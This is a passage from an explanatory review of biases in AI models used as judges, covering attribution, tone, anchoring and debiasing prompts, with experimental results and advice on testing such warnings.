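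When the prompt named no source, average agreement was generally above 90%. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person" and at 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Telling the models that they had written a statement themselves also lowered agreement for three of the four, whereas some judges favor their own writing when authorship is hidden.

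A writer's nationality is not evidence for or against these statements, so the drop is a bias. A label identifying the writer as a specialist, however, might be evidence on a technical question. The nationality label doesn't change the text's truth or valence, so the average drop is a change in directional bias, $m$. The study has no ground truth or measure of tone, so it can't show whether the label also changed how strongly truth or valence affects the scores. Because the starting scores were high, agreement also had much more room to fall than to rise.

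### Telling a judge to ignore tone

General changes to the judging prompt probably do little to reduce tone bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 126 papers rewritten to sound either more or less confident. The two styles still received very different scores when the prompt omitted the review criteria, the request for fair feedback or the separate sub-scores. Telling the model to give substantial weight to style created a preference for native-sounding English that was absent before, but there the model was following an instruction that changed the task.

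*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested the opposite instruction. The standard prompt already told judges to put factual accuracy first and avoid bias. The new one also described sentiment bias and told them not to let an option's emotional tone influence the choice. Similar warnings covered confident wording and invented citations, with 500 questions for each. These are the percentages of correct choices before and after the warning:

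| Warning about | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 86.4 → 90.8 | 86.2 → 86.0 | 78.9 → 81.2 |
| Confident wording | 99.0 → 99.0 | 92.4 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 96.4 |
| Invented citations | 78.8 → 90.6 | 71.2 → 82.8 | 51.0 → 74.8 |

With the warning about tone, Claude got 22 more of the 500 questions right, Gemma got about 11 more, and gpt-oss did not improve. The warning about citations worked much better, perhaps because citations are easier to spot and ignore than tone. A second method had each judge check its own verdict for sentiment bias and then decide again. This raised accuracy by 3.2 to 3.6 points for all three judges but required extra calls.

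Higher accuracy doesn't show that the judges ignored tone. The warning describes sentiment bias as favoring positive language, so it could bias a judge against cheerful answers. If the wrong options are the cheerful ones, moving the valence force from 0.4 to −0.2 would improve accuracy as much as any other reduction of 0.6, but cheerful right answers would lose points. This is a serious risk because current judges already penalize emotional wording in correct answers. A test of the warning therefore needs right and wrong answers in both tones, and the goal should be a valence force near zero rather than the largest possible reduction.

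Other prompt improvements have the same limitation. Sadman Soumik's 2026 paper *Judging the Judges*, which shares its main title with the 2024 study of leniency, compared several strategies on 400 pairs of answers labeled with human preferences. Requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points, but had no significant effect on the other four judges. Agreement can also rise because a judge's verdicts have moved closer to people's preferences in tone.

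An experiment on a different bias shows that a warning can remove a force and leave a shift in the overall level. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told judges that a text was a revision and had received a low score earlier. The earlier score was random, but seven of eight judges gave lower scores on average as a result. The researchers then tried a warning to disregard such information, using GPT-4.1 and one summary that it scored from 0 to 5:

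| Prompt | Score without the earlier score | Score with it | Change | Slope on the earlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| With warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The warning reduced the slope, which is a bias force, to about zero. GPT-4.1 no longer gave higher scores when the earlier score was higher, but the presence of any earlier score still lowered its own by almost half a point. The second column shows that the warning raised scores even when there was no earlier score to disregard. A developer who looked only at the third column could therefore mistake the rise from 3.82 to 4.04 for the removal of about half the bias. An instruction to ignore tone needs the same control, which is to score a set of plain answers with and without the instruction.

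This result comes from one summary, so we can't tell how general it is, and the same warning worked better on another task. When GPT-4.1 classified 219 business messages, adding a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there.

Strong instructions to ignore presentation can also make a judge miss real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that required ties. As the prompts became stricter, GPT-5.5 went from choosing slightly worse answers with citations 50.5% of the time to never choosing them. The judges still recognized clear errors at least 93% of the time. But when both answers were correct and one left out a necessary reasoning step, the stricter prompts made the judges declare many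 ties, even though two human annotators had both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 such pairs.

Whether those ties are mistakes depends on the instruction. One of the stricter prompts put correctness first, and both answers were correct, so a tie may have been the right result under that prompt. The developer would still lose information about quality. A comparison of prompts needs answers at several levels of quality to detect this loss.

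Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss by splitting the work into two calls. The first call turns both answers into records that omit citations and source labels but keep the reasoning and any gaps in it. The second compares the records. Judges then chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a missing step. For tone, a developer could have a model rewrite every answer in neutral language before the judge scores it. This would not change the judge's valence force, but it would reduce the differences in valence that the force acts on. The neutral versions would need the same factual checks as the rewrites in a test set.
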